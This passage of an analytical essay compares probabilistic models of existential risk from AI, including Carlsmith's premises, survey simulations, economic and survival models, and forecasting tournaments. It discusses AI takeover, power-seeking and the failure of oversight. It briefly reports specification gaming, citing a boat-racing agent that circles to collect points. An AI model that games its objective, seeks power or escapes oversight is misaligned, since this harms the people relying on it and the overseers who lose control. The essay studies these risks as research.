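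A larger set of comparisons comes from a 2022 survey in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* by the health economist Alex Bates, who also posted the essay online as Froolow. Bates entered it in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker offering prizes for essays that changed its mind about AI. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk about an adapted version of Carlsmith's steps. Respondents were to assume that someone had invented artificial general intelligence. The adapted version had no 2070 deadline, and it used a separate step to exclude cases in which people deliberately told the AI to do something catastrophic. Fourteen of the 42 described themselves as at least marginally expert.

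| Forecaster | Multiplying the steps | Fewer steps, or a direct estimate | Second total ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 4.6% (three steps) | 0.9 |
| Soares | 69% | 77% (three steps) | 1.1 |
| Bates's 42 respondents | 18.7% | 23.2% | 1.2 |
| The 14 self-described experts among them | 29.6% | 39.1% | 1.3 |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% | 1.5 |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | about 2% | 5 |
| Superforecasters' medians, May 2023 | 0.2% | 1% | 5 |

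All but one of the second totals are higher, which fits the charge that multiplying makes estimates too low. But most of the differences are modest, and the two large ones belong to forecasters whose totals were already very small. None is close to the gap between Soares's 77% and Carlsmith's 5%. Soares and Carlsmith mainly disagree about AI and people, and changing the number of steps would not resolve that disagreement.

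The table also doesn't show that the higher totals are more accurate. Some direct estimates include routes that skip a step, so they ought to be higher. People can also overestimate the probability of a vivid story when they don't consider everything it requires. Carlsmith points out that a bias in one method doesn't make another method better. The comparison gives a reason to raise a multiplied total somewhat, perhaps by a quarter or a half in the middle of the range, and to be especially unsure about totals well below 1%.

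### Uncertainty about every step at once

Carlsmith's low and high values for all the premises give a range of about 1% to 40%. It takes less disagreement over each premise to produce that range than it seems to. Six equal probabilities multiply to about 1% if each is 46%, and to about 40% if each is 86%.

Carlsmith also had a computer pick a random value from a range for each premise. This gave a narrower spread of totals, because six independent choices are rarely all low or all high. He warned that the method misses some correlations. If a forecaster has misjudged people's competence in general, for example, several of the numbers will be wrong in the same direction.

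Bates ran a similar simulation with the survey answers, using a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to why nobody has detected alien civilisations. For each step, the computer picked one respondent's answer at random. It then multiplied the answers, and repeated the whole process 5,000 times. About half of the totals were below 3%, while around 5% were 50% or more. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and gave 1.6% as the best single estimate.

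Low answers have so much influence because high ones can't offset them. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% would leave that total unchanged. Bates is right that this is easy to miss when one looks only at the average answer for each step.

The 1.6% is much less convincing as a probability of catastrophe because it is a geometric mean, which gives very small numbers far more weight than an ordinary average does. In the example of the competent and incompetent institutions, the risk is equally likely to be 4% or 63%. A person deciding how much to spend on prevention should use the ordinary average, 33.5%, rather than the geometric mean, 16%. For Bates's simulation, the ordinary average is about 9.6%.

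Mixing different people's answers can also distort the total. Suppose the two kinds of institution are instead two forecasters, one who gives the last two steps 40% and 10%, for a total of 4%, and another who gives them 90% and 70%, for a total of 63%. Drawing each step's answer at random from either forecaster also produces totals of 28% and 9%, which neither believes, and lowers the average from 33.5% to 26%. This repeats the conditioning mistake. Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Keeping each respondent's answers together raises the arithmetic mean of the totals from about 9.6% to about 17.3%, and the geometric mean from 1.6% to about 2.3%.

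Bates also merged some of the steps, leaving four, and found that the geometric mean hardly changed. This doesn't answer Soares's objection, because Bates combined answers that people had already given, so any excess caution at each step would carry over into the merged figures. A proper test would give the shorter list to people who had never seen the longer one.

The simulation also shows how much people disagree and where. The self-described experts differed most from the survey as a whole on whether an AI that had gained dangerous opportunities would go on to disempower humanity. They gave this 76% on average, compared with 57% for all respondents. They were only slightly more pessimistic about alignment, at 76% against 73%, so most of the gap between the two groups' totals comes from the experts' greater doubt that people would contain a system that was already misbehaving.

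## Where other models put the social steps

Carlsmith has no separate premise for the decision to deploy an AI system, and Soares's three-step version uses one number for everything from deployment to catastrophe. In other models, a government ban or a refusal to hand power to machines may have its own probability, be part of a more technical step, or be left out.

### Takeover in an economic model

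The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use four probabilities. "P(doom)" is an informal name for the probability that AI destroys humanity or permanently disempowers it. In their model:

- *p*₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period. This is AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans, without human help.
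- *p*₂ is the probability of an AI takeover if transformative AI arrives. AI then makes the most important decisions and humans can no longer interfere.
- *p*₃ is the probability that the AI's goals conflict with human flourishing, given a takeover.
- *p*₄ is the probability that an AI with good goals at the takeover is not corrigible, meaning that it can't correct its objective when circumstances change or new information appears.

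The formula is

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

The first term covers AI that is misaligned from the start. The second covers AI that starts with good goals and goes wrong later, for example by continuing to emit a pollutant after its dangers have become clear. If all four probabilities are 50%, the terms are 12.5% and 6.25%, which add up to about 19%.

Growiec and Prettner call that position radically agnostic. It is one of nine sets of probabilities they chose to match overall estimates from well-known people and groups, and they warn that the separate probabilities are only illustrations. As far as they know, nobody has asked experts to estimate the four probabilities.

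Takeover is the most social of the four steps, although part of it is technical. People gain by letting AI make decisions, which is the economic reason to expect a takeover. A firm that keeps slower human managers may lose to a rival that doesn't, so even firms that want to keep control may give it up. The technical reason is that training may produce systems that try to take power. A single number covers both the power people hand over and the power AI seizes.

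The formula has no term for deployment. A decision never to build transformative AI would lower *p*₁, while a decision to build it but not use it would lower *p*₂, because the definition covers any AI that would automate all labour "if implemented", whether or not it is used.

Growiec and Prettner calculate that a benevolent planner with a realistic aversion to risk might prefer to do without transformative AI if the risk of extinction can't be reduced to zero. No such planner exists, so *p*₁ has to be forecast rather than chosen. They compare the race between developers to a situation in which nobody can credibly promise to cooperate. Even if the United States solved this problem at home, they expect the effort to fail unless China and others joined.

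Changing the social step has a larger effect than changing either of the technical steps that follow it. If every step starts at 50%, halving the probability of takeover halves the total to 9.4%. Halving the probability of misalignment lowers the total only to 15.6%, because an AI that starts out aligned can still go wrong later. Even if the AI is certain to be aligned at the takeover, the total is still 12.5%.

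But halving *p*₂ may be harder than it looks, because refusing to hand over power doesn't by itself stop AI from seizing it. Suppose that transformative AI arrives in 100 possible worlds and takes over in 50 of them. In 30 of the 50, people hand over power, and the AI is misaligned in 10. In the other 20, AI seizes power, and it is misaligned in 15. If people then refuse half of the handovers, takeovers fall from 50 to 35, but 20 of the 35 involve misaligned AI, so *p*₃ rises from 50% to 57%. The total falls from 18.75% to 15%. A forecaster who lowered *p*₂ and left *p*₃ alone would get 13.1%, which is too optimistic.

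In this model, people can correct a dangerous system only before a takeover. Growiec and Prettner expect a takeover to be irreversible because AI's abilities will grow much faster than human ones. *p*₄ measures whether the AI can fix itself, although the word "corrigible" might suggest that it measures whether people can fix the AI. A forecaster who thinks governments might win back power after ten years can include this belief only by redefining *p*₂ as the probability of a takeover that lasts.

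The model also differs greatly from Carlsmith's on the loss of human control. Carlsmith gives a 95% chance that disempowerment is a catastrophe. In this model, with 50% for each of the two later steps, one takeover in four ends well, in an economy that grows at machine speed for human benefit. The economists think growth that fast requires a takeover, because human decision-makers would slow it down. Keeping people in charge therefore rules out both the worst and the best outcomes in their model.

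### A ban as a way to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, list ways for humanity to survive. They describe four:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would make it extremely powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
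- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable systems that do have such goals.

Humanity survives if any one of these protections works. If *t*, *c*, *a* and *o* are the probabilities that each works, assuming that the ones before it have failed, then

P(destruction) = (1 − *t*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *a*)(1 − *o*).

The ban is the most clearly social protection, but oversight also depends on human operators and regulators. Cappelen and colleagues calculate the total for several imaginary forecasters. The last column below shows how each total changes if a ban has no chance.

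| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction | Destruction with no chance of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 27% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 68.4% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

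Losing the ban multiplies the strong optimist's risk by ten but raises the pessimist's by only a ninth. The cultural plateau fan loses the most in absolute terms, with an increase of about 20 percentage points. (A caption in the preprint describes the total as a product of the chances of survival, but the published figures multiply the chances of failure, as they should.)

Cappelen and colleagues think a total risk below about 5% is hard to justify. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must still give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance to keep the total that low. Their approach is partly meant to make sceptics explain how humanity will survive, rather than only criticise stories about its destruction.

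#### The same ban in Carlsmith's model

Suppose a forecaster comes to believe that governments have a 30% chance of banning dangerous AI in time. In the survival model, the forecaster enters 30% for the ban, which multiplies the risk by 0.7. Carlsmith's argument has no premise about a ban, so the forecaster has to lower one of its existing probabilities, perhaps cutting high-impact failures from 65% to 45.5%. That also multiplies the total risk by 0.7, from 5.1% to 3.6%.

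Both models use the same arithmetic, but the survival model explicitly includes the possibility of a ban, whereas a forecaster using Carlsmith's premises has to remember to consider it. Carlsmith's total is too low if it leaves out a route to catastrophe, while the survival model's total is too high if it leaves out a route to safety.

The philosopher Leonard Dung made this second point. In their published replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, but they doubt that it overestimates it by much. They compare the method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter as reasons the friend might stay away. The friend might stay away for some other reason, but probably won't.

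Dung's main example of a missing route is a world with many superhuman AIs, in which aligned ones restrain the others. Cappelen and colleagues are willing to add this as a fifth protection. If the moderate optimist gave it a 20% chance of working after the other four had failed, the estimated risk would fall from 6.25% to 5%. They are unsure how much it would help, since the AIs might fight instead of bargaining, and making an AI safe might make it weaker than its rivals.

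#### Accidents that lead to a ban

A major accident can also have opposite roles in the two models. A trillion-dollar failure is the fourth of Carlsmith's six steps towards catastrophe, whereas Cappelen and colleagues suggest that an accident may finally persuade governments to ban dangerous research.

They imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops a powerful AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody halts AI development. Ten years later, a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They conclude that preventing accidents can have a hidden downside, and they want safety researchers to prepare to use any accident that does happen to build support for a ban. They stress in their replies that this doesn't mean causing an accident.

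Under the formula, if the safety technology lowers the moderate optimist's chance of a ban from 50% to 40%, the risk rises from 6.25% to 7.5%. To offset this, the technology would have to raise the chance of alignment from 50% to about 58%. But the story works only if the destruction of a city would lead to a ban and its narrow escape would not. Cappelen and colleagues say that a near-accident might be enough to bring about a ban. They also accept that preventing a particular accident may hardly affect the chance of a ban, and would spare its victims.

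They expect many small accidents but few that are large enough to persuade people. People would also have to agree that AI had clearly caused the accident and that no simple repair would have prevented it. The precedents are mixed. The *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships, but governments still allow cars, which kill more than a million people a year.

A ban in one region might also do little for the rest of the world. Two critics, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, suggested that anger about rapid automation might produce a ban. Cappelen and colleagues reply that unrest among European workers would have little influence on Chinese policy, and that countries without a ban would gain an economic lead. They couldn't think of a case where such unrest had permanently ended automation across an industry. The closest example they found was New Jersey, where drivers still can't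 pump their own petrol because of an old law inspired partly by fears of automation. AI also becomes harder to remove as people use it more widely.

The numbers for a ban also don't transfer easily between models, because Cappelen and colleagues ask about survival over a few thousand years, while Carlsmith's deadline is 2070. A ban with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has a 64% chance of lasting from 2026 to 2070, but only about a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. Someone who gives a 30% chance to a ban that lasts for millennia should give a considerably higher chance to one that lasts until 2070.

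The survival model's definition of destruction is also narrower than Carlsmith's definition of disempowerment. It includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It excludes a world that AI governs while leaving people free in their private lives, which Carlsmith would count as disempowerment. The longer period raises the survival model's totals relative to his, while the narrower definition lowers them.

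### Risk under different levels of political support

Another approach is to choose the social conditions first and then estimate the risk under each. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) describes five plans, A to E, for reducing the risk from misaligned AI. Each plan requires less institutional support than the one before. Under Plan D, a small team inside an AI company has limited computing power for safety work. Under Plan E, almost nobody is making a dedicated effort, and the priority is to build political will. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

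Social conditions have far more influence in these figures than they appear to have in Carlsmith's premises. If Plans A and E were the only possibilities and equally likely, the overall risk would be 41%. Moving ten percentage points of probability from E to A would lower it by 6.8 points, more than Carlsmith's entire original estimate.

The gap between 7% and 75% does not isolate the effect of political support, because a world in which institutions cooperate may also be one in which AI progress was slow or the early warnings were unmistakable, which would have made it safer anyway. The percentages are also one researcher's judgement. Still, they show that Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty depends on an implicit assumption about the funding, time and staff available. An engineering problem that a well-funded project could manage with time to spare may be nearly hopeless for a few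 people in a hurry.

Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into improving Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. The plan with the lowest risk isn't necessarily the best one to work on, since it may never get the support it needs.

### Separate pathways

All of these estimates concern AI that ends up acting against human interests. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that no single product can represent the other ways AI might contribute to an existential outcome. If a forecaster scored capability, autonomy, access and other properties from zero to one and multiplied the scores, one zero would make the result zero. A system with no autonomy would therefore appear harmless, even though a person could still use its answers to do enormous harm.

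They separate four pathways and give each its own function. All four functions include the system's capability, its access to the outside world, and the weakness of safeguards and governance. Each also has variables of its own:

- Autonomous misalignment depends on the system's autonomy, persistence, strategic competence and degree of misalignment.
- Misuse depends on how harmful the user's purposes are.
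- Organisational failure depends on the vulnerability of the organisation using the system.
- Competitive deployment depends on the pressure to deploy.

Deployment has its own pathway, and governance affects every pathway. The scores are not probabilities, and Sienicki and Sienicki don't say how to combine the scores, because the pathways overlap. For example, competition may weaken safeguards, and a careless organisation may give a misaligned system more access.

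For probabilities they use a separate equation, which follows from the definition of conditional probability:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*) + P(existential outcome without that catastrophe).

The catastrophe here is a civilisation-scale disaster, and *Q* is the probability that humanity then avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. The last term covers futures without such a disaster, including ones in which people delegate more and more decisions until they can no longer take them back.

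Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers, but their equation can be illustrated with Carlsmith's. If the catastrophe in the equation is his high-impact failure, its probability is 13.5%. Given that failure, the chance of disempowerment that is also an existential catastrophe is 0.40 × 0.95, or 38%, so *Q* is 62% and the first term is 13.5% × 38%, or 5.1%. The last term is zero because his six premises cover only existential catastrophes that involve such a failure. A forecaster who added a 2% chance of a gradual, permanent loss of control without such a failure would get a total of 7.1%.

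The equation also helps to explain why better governance can make a later step look worse. Imagine 100 worlds in which 10 catastrophes occur and one of them is existential, so *Q* is 90%. Governments then learn to prevent six of the recoverable catastrophes. One of the remaining four is existential, so *Q* falls to 75%, although the existential risk is still 1 in 100. If governments also prevented the existential catastrophe half the time, the existential risk would halve, but *Q* would still be below 90%. A forecaster who expects better responses to warnings may therefore have good reason to assign a lower probability to Carlsmith's fourth premise and a higher one to his fifth.

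Sienicki and Sienicki also describe how social safeguards can fail while the institutions behind them keep working. Operators may give a system broad access for convenience, so it has no need to escape. An organisation may have the authority to shut a system down but be unable to keep an essential service running without it.

They propose measuring narrower probabilities, such as the chance that people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, and the chance that they stop it once they have. If these were 80% and 70%, people would detect and stop the behaviour 56% of the time. Researchers could test these estimates on current systems, but they can't test estimates of the chance of human extinction that way. A good record with small incidents might not carry over to a disaster that damaged the institutions responsible for responding.

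This approach avoids forcing different dangers into one sequence, but it doesn't give a total risk. Two readers could agree with the whole analysis while one puts the risk at 0.1% and the other at 50%. It is more useful as a list of what a numerical estimate should cover than as an alternative to one.

### Social premises outside an evidence review

A model can include a social step without any evidence about it. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, ask four main questions about power-seeking AI, one of which is why people would develop and deploy dangerous systems. Their answers, which include competition and deception, largely match Carlsmith's. Deployment has a clearer place in their account than in his premises, but they assign it no probability.

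Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, looked for evidence on a narrower set of claims and matched them to Carlsmith's premises in a table. The review covers misalignment, which corresponds to his premise about alignment difficulty, and power-seeking, which corresponds to his premise about high-impact failures. Timelines, disempowerment and catastrophe also have counterparts in the table but are outside the review's scope. The table has no counterpart for Carlsmith's incentives premise.

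The review therefore omits two of the three premises that seem social and covers only the technical side of the third. It considers whether AI systems will seek power, but not whether people will ignore warnings or whether the damage will reach a trillion dollars. Recasting Carlsmith's alignment premise as a claim about the goals that AI systems develop also removes his comparison between safe systems and unsafe ones that people would still want to use.

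Hadshar's review again treats deployment as a condition for serious harm. Hadshar found strong evidence of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal wording of its objective without doing what its designers wanted. In one example, an AI playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. This kind of fault could cause a disaster only if it were subtle enough for people to deploy the system where the stakes are high.

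Hadshar found the evidence as a whole concerning but inconclusive, and in 2023 knew of no public example of misaligned power-seeking by an AI system. Later incidents have changed that evidence, but four of Carlsmith's premises are still outside the review's scope. On his original numbers, those four multiply to about 20%. Even if research made the other two premises, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures, certain, his total would rise only to that figure, and much of the remaining doubt would be about incentives and disempowerment.

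### Building, deploying and correcting

The table shows where each model puts the decision to build dangerous AI, the decision to deploy it, and people's attempts to correct it.

| Model | Building | Deploying | Correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Reasons to build are in the incentives premise; the decision has no premise | Split between alignment difficulty and high-impact failures | High-impact failures and disempowerment |
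| Growiec and Prettner | Arrival (*p*₁) | Takeover (*p*₂) | Takeover (*p*₂); afterwards only the AI can correct itself (*p*₄) |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Cultural plateau | No separate protection | Oversight, or a ban after an accident |
| Greenblatt | Within the overall risk of each plan | Within the overall risk of each plan | Within the overall risk of each plan |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Governance, in all four pathways | Mainly the competitive and organisational pathways | Safeguards before a catastrophe, *Q* after it |
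| Bales and colleagues | One question, shared with deployment | One question, shared with building | No separate question |
| Hadshar | No counterpart to the incentives premise | No separate claim | Part of disempowerment, outside the review's scope |

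## How far forecasts of social choices can be trusted

Some forecasts of what people will do have good evidence behind them. For example, FRI asked the superforecaster Dan Mayland what share of American ride-hailing trips would be in self-driving cars. Mayland explains in FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he started from the share in late 2024, about 0.27%, and assumed it would roughly double every year. That gave him 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. He then considered how he might be wrong, for instance if an accident led regulators to restrict the cars.

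The superforecasters gave a 5% chance that a trillion-dollar AI failure would lead to disempowerment, meaning that people never regain control. They could not base this estimate on how often people have recovered from such failures, because no AI system has caused one that large.

### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in their newsletter in 2024, they argue that forecasters can't justify these estimates to a sceptic, because they have no past cases, reliable theory or good record on similar questions to draw on.

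An insurer predicts a driver's accidents from those of similar drivers, whom forecasters call a reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI catastrophe, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The social steps have closer precedents, but these support different forecasts. A forecaster who thinks of nuclear power will expect a strong response to an AI accident, while one who thinks of Covid-19 will expect a weak one.

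Scientists can estimate the risk from very large asteroids without having seen one hit. They have observed thousands of small impacts, can work out from these how rare large ones are, and can calculate how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory connecting small AI incidents with large ones. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. Even an established trend would describe today's systems, and both the later technology and society's reaction to it are very uncertain.

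A good record is also little evidence that a forecaster's small probabilities are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a probability below 1%. The second forecaster will greatly exaggerate some risks, giving 1% to events with a one-in-a-million chance. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and their scores are almost the same. Telling them apart with the logarithmic score, a common way to grade forecasts, takes on the order of 1/*f*⁴ forecasts, where *f* is the lowest probability the second forecaster will give. That is a hundred million forecasts for a floor of 1%, and about 160,000 for a floor of 5%. Even an excellent record would therefore leave us unsure whether a forecaster's 5% should be 0.5%.

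Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk may be more likely to take up forecasting. Under logarithmic scoring, forecasters who call an event impossible also receive an infinite penalty if it happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher probability.

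Their objection is partly political. They believe that governments owe an explanation to anyone whose freedom they restrict, such as companies that want to release their AI models openly, and that a forecaster's hunch is a weak explanation. They don't object to forecasting as research, or to forecasts of nearer and more measurable things such as AI's economic effects.

### Reasons to give numbers anyway

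Aryeh Englander, a reader who commented on the essay when the newsletter was called AI Snake Oil, replied that the uncertainty applies to low estimates of risk as well as high ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented situation. They answer that people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof. This is a reasonable principle for deciding what a government may do, but it doesn't make a low probability any more accurate than a high one.

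In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, then a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, defended the use of probabilities, partly because they let people check who has been consistently right about AI progress. This works for forecasts whose outcomes will soon be known, but nobody could score a forecast of disempowerment in time to use the result.

A better reply is that people rely on probabilities whether or not they state them. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, makes this point in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Politicians who hold hearings on existential risk from AI must think the risk is large enough to matter, but they rarely say how large. Published estimates give them a number to disagree with. Karger compares this to inflation, where economists have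 surveyed forecasters' expectations for decades.

Karger also admits that researchers don't know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events. In a survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people gave them as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An FRI employee commenting on FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* thought experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible to this effect. That seems likely, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change estimates by a factor of a thousand.

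Carlsmith defends his numbers on the grounds that they communicate better than words. "Significant risk" might mean 1% to one reader and 30% to another, while readers can at least learn from a rough number what its author believes. An example from Narayanan and Kapoor supports this, although it seems at first to count against it. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. The experts noticed that she meant something different by optimism only because she gave a number. If she had just called herself an optimist, they would probably have assumed that she thought the risk was tiny.

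### Forecasts that change what people do

A government may change its policy because of a forecast, which can make the forecast wrong. Suppose AI agents have a 40% chance of causing a banking crisis within five years if the government does nothing, and a 10% chance if it makes banks limit what the agents can do. The government will impose these limits only if forecasters put the risk at 20% or more. Publishing any number from 20% up therefore lowers the risk to 10%, and publishing any lower number leaves it at 40%, so no published number can match the actual risk.

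An accurate number may exist if the government responds less abruptly. Let *p* be the published probability, and suppose the chance that the government adopts the rule is 2*p*. The risk is then

0.40 − 0.30 × 2*p*,

which equals *p* when *p* is 25%. The government then has a 50% chance of adopting the rule, and the risk is halfway between 40% and 10%. But to find this number, forecasters have to predict how people will react to their own forecast.

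A successful warning can also make forecasters look foolish. Suppose they publish an estimate of 40%, the government adopts the rule and no crisis follows. If they were right about both the danger and the rule, there was a 90% chance of no crisis, but critics may still say that there was never much danger.

Some forecasts help make themselves come true. If companies believe there is a 95% chance that their rivals will ignore a voluntary pause, each has a reason to ignore it too. A reassuring forecast can do a different kind of harm, because governments that read the superforecasters' 5% as a sign that they would regain control anyway might not prepare, which would raise the probability.

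A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a related argument that the probabilistic approach is useless for AI risk. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and everybody was sure that engineers would deflect it, the probability of an impact would be near zero, but someone would still have to deflect it. Astronomers avoid this problem by estimating the risk without any human response. Forecasters can't do that for AI, because AI wouldn't exist without human activity and companies already try to make their systems controllable, since that makes them better products.

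That goes too far, because forecasters can compare particular policies without imagining a world where nobody does anything about safety. In the banking example, they could publish both the 40% without the rule and the 10% with it, and the government's decision would not make either number wrong. Greenblatt similarly gives separate estimates for different levels of political support, whereas Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment already includes whatever response he expects. People can check only one forecast in each pair, though, because nobody will see what would have happened under the other policy.

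### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best evidence about the forecasters themselves comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which FRI ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats including AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. The superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI experts' was 3%. FRI reported that few people changed their minds, despite cash rewards for persuading others.

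By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on these overall, and that both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters couldn't beat two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue.

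Both groups expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
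| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better here, but the four results are not independent. Language models improved quickly at many things, so anyone who failed to foresee this was likely to be wrong on all four. Nor were the forecasters pessimistic about all technology, since both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. The machines captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

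FRI also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-run risk, so we can't use short-range accuracy to choose between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. The questions are also a weak test of social judgement, such as predicting how governments would behave after an unprecedented disaster. Many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and a forecaster can do well on these by expecting more of the same.

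A survey of 421 people's forecasts for 2025 offers a partial test of how well people predict social choices. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecasts were mostly close for AI's scores on technical tests but much less accurate for its effects on the world. Forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Some also overestimated how reluctant AI companies would be to report high scores on a hacking test.

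The error about public opinion is the most relevant to Carlsmith's argument, because a political response to warnings depends partly on how worried voters are. Three-quarters of these forecasters saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction, and they may have assumed that other people would soon share their concern. This is limited evidence, however, because it comes from one question about one year.

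### AGI forecasts and progress since 2023

In May 2023, the superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises gave AGI a 12% chance of existing by 2043. Nobody can score that forecast yet, but superforecasters now expect AGI much sooner. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports FRI's April and May 2026 survey of a panel that included superforecasters. The median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected this by 2047. These figures imply about a 40% chance by 2047, whereas the 2023 group gave a chance that high only for 2070. The people and the definitions of AGI were different, so the 23-year gap is only a rough measure of how far opinion has moved.

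Even the 2026 panel may have been too cautious. It forecast how long a software task the best AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' and superforecasters' medians were about three and a half hours. But the testing organisation METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed.

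Some forecasts about technology also depend on what institutions do. The panel had earlier given about a 20% chance that by 2030 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. As Mayland points out, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, recognizes the solution. The institute requires a published proof, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. For the Poincaré conjecture, the first of the seven to be solved, the process took seven years. If an AI found a correct proof in 2029, the question would still resolve as "no".

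### Carlsmith on deferring to superforecasters

Carlsmith wrote in 2023 that the superforecasters' numbers had made him slightly less worried. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did.

He accepted that he had to move at least a little. If higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, then lower numbers had to make him less so. How much less depends on how surprising the result was. For illustration, suppose that before seeing the results he put the risk at 10%, saw an 80% chance that the superforecasters would be less worried than he was, and would have gone up to 14% if they weren't. His estimate after the expected result, *x*, has to satisfy

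0.80 × *x* + 0.20 × 14% = 10%,

which gives *x* = 9%. A result he mostly expected should lower his estimate by only one percentage point.

Carlsmith also saw some evidence for the superforecasters' view. Financial markets and academic economists didn't seem to expect explosive growth from AI, which made him more sceptical of his own reasoning. The tournament's later results support his reluctance to defer to the superforecasters on how fast AI will improve. But no one has tested either him or them on what governments would do after a failure, so the results don't show that he is the better judge of that.

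### What would change each side's mind

Some participants thought the tournament's arguments were too shallow to change anyone's mind. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, wrote in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions instead of concentrating it on the main disagreements. Many of his fellow superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look at it closely. Another participant, commenting on the blog Astral Codex Ten, agreed that the format was unsuited to deep disagreements but thought the people with a superficial understanding of machine learning were mostly on the worried side.

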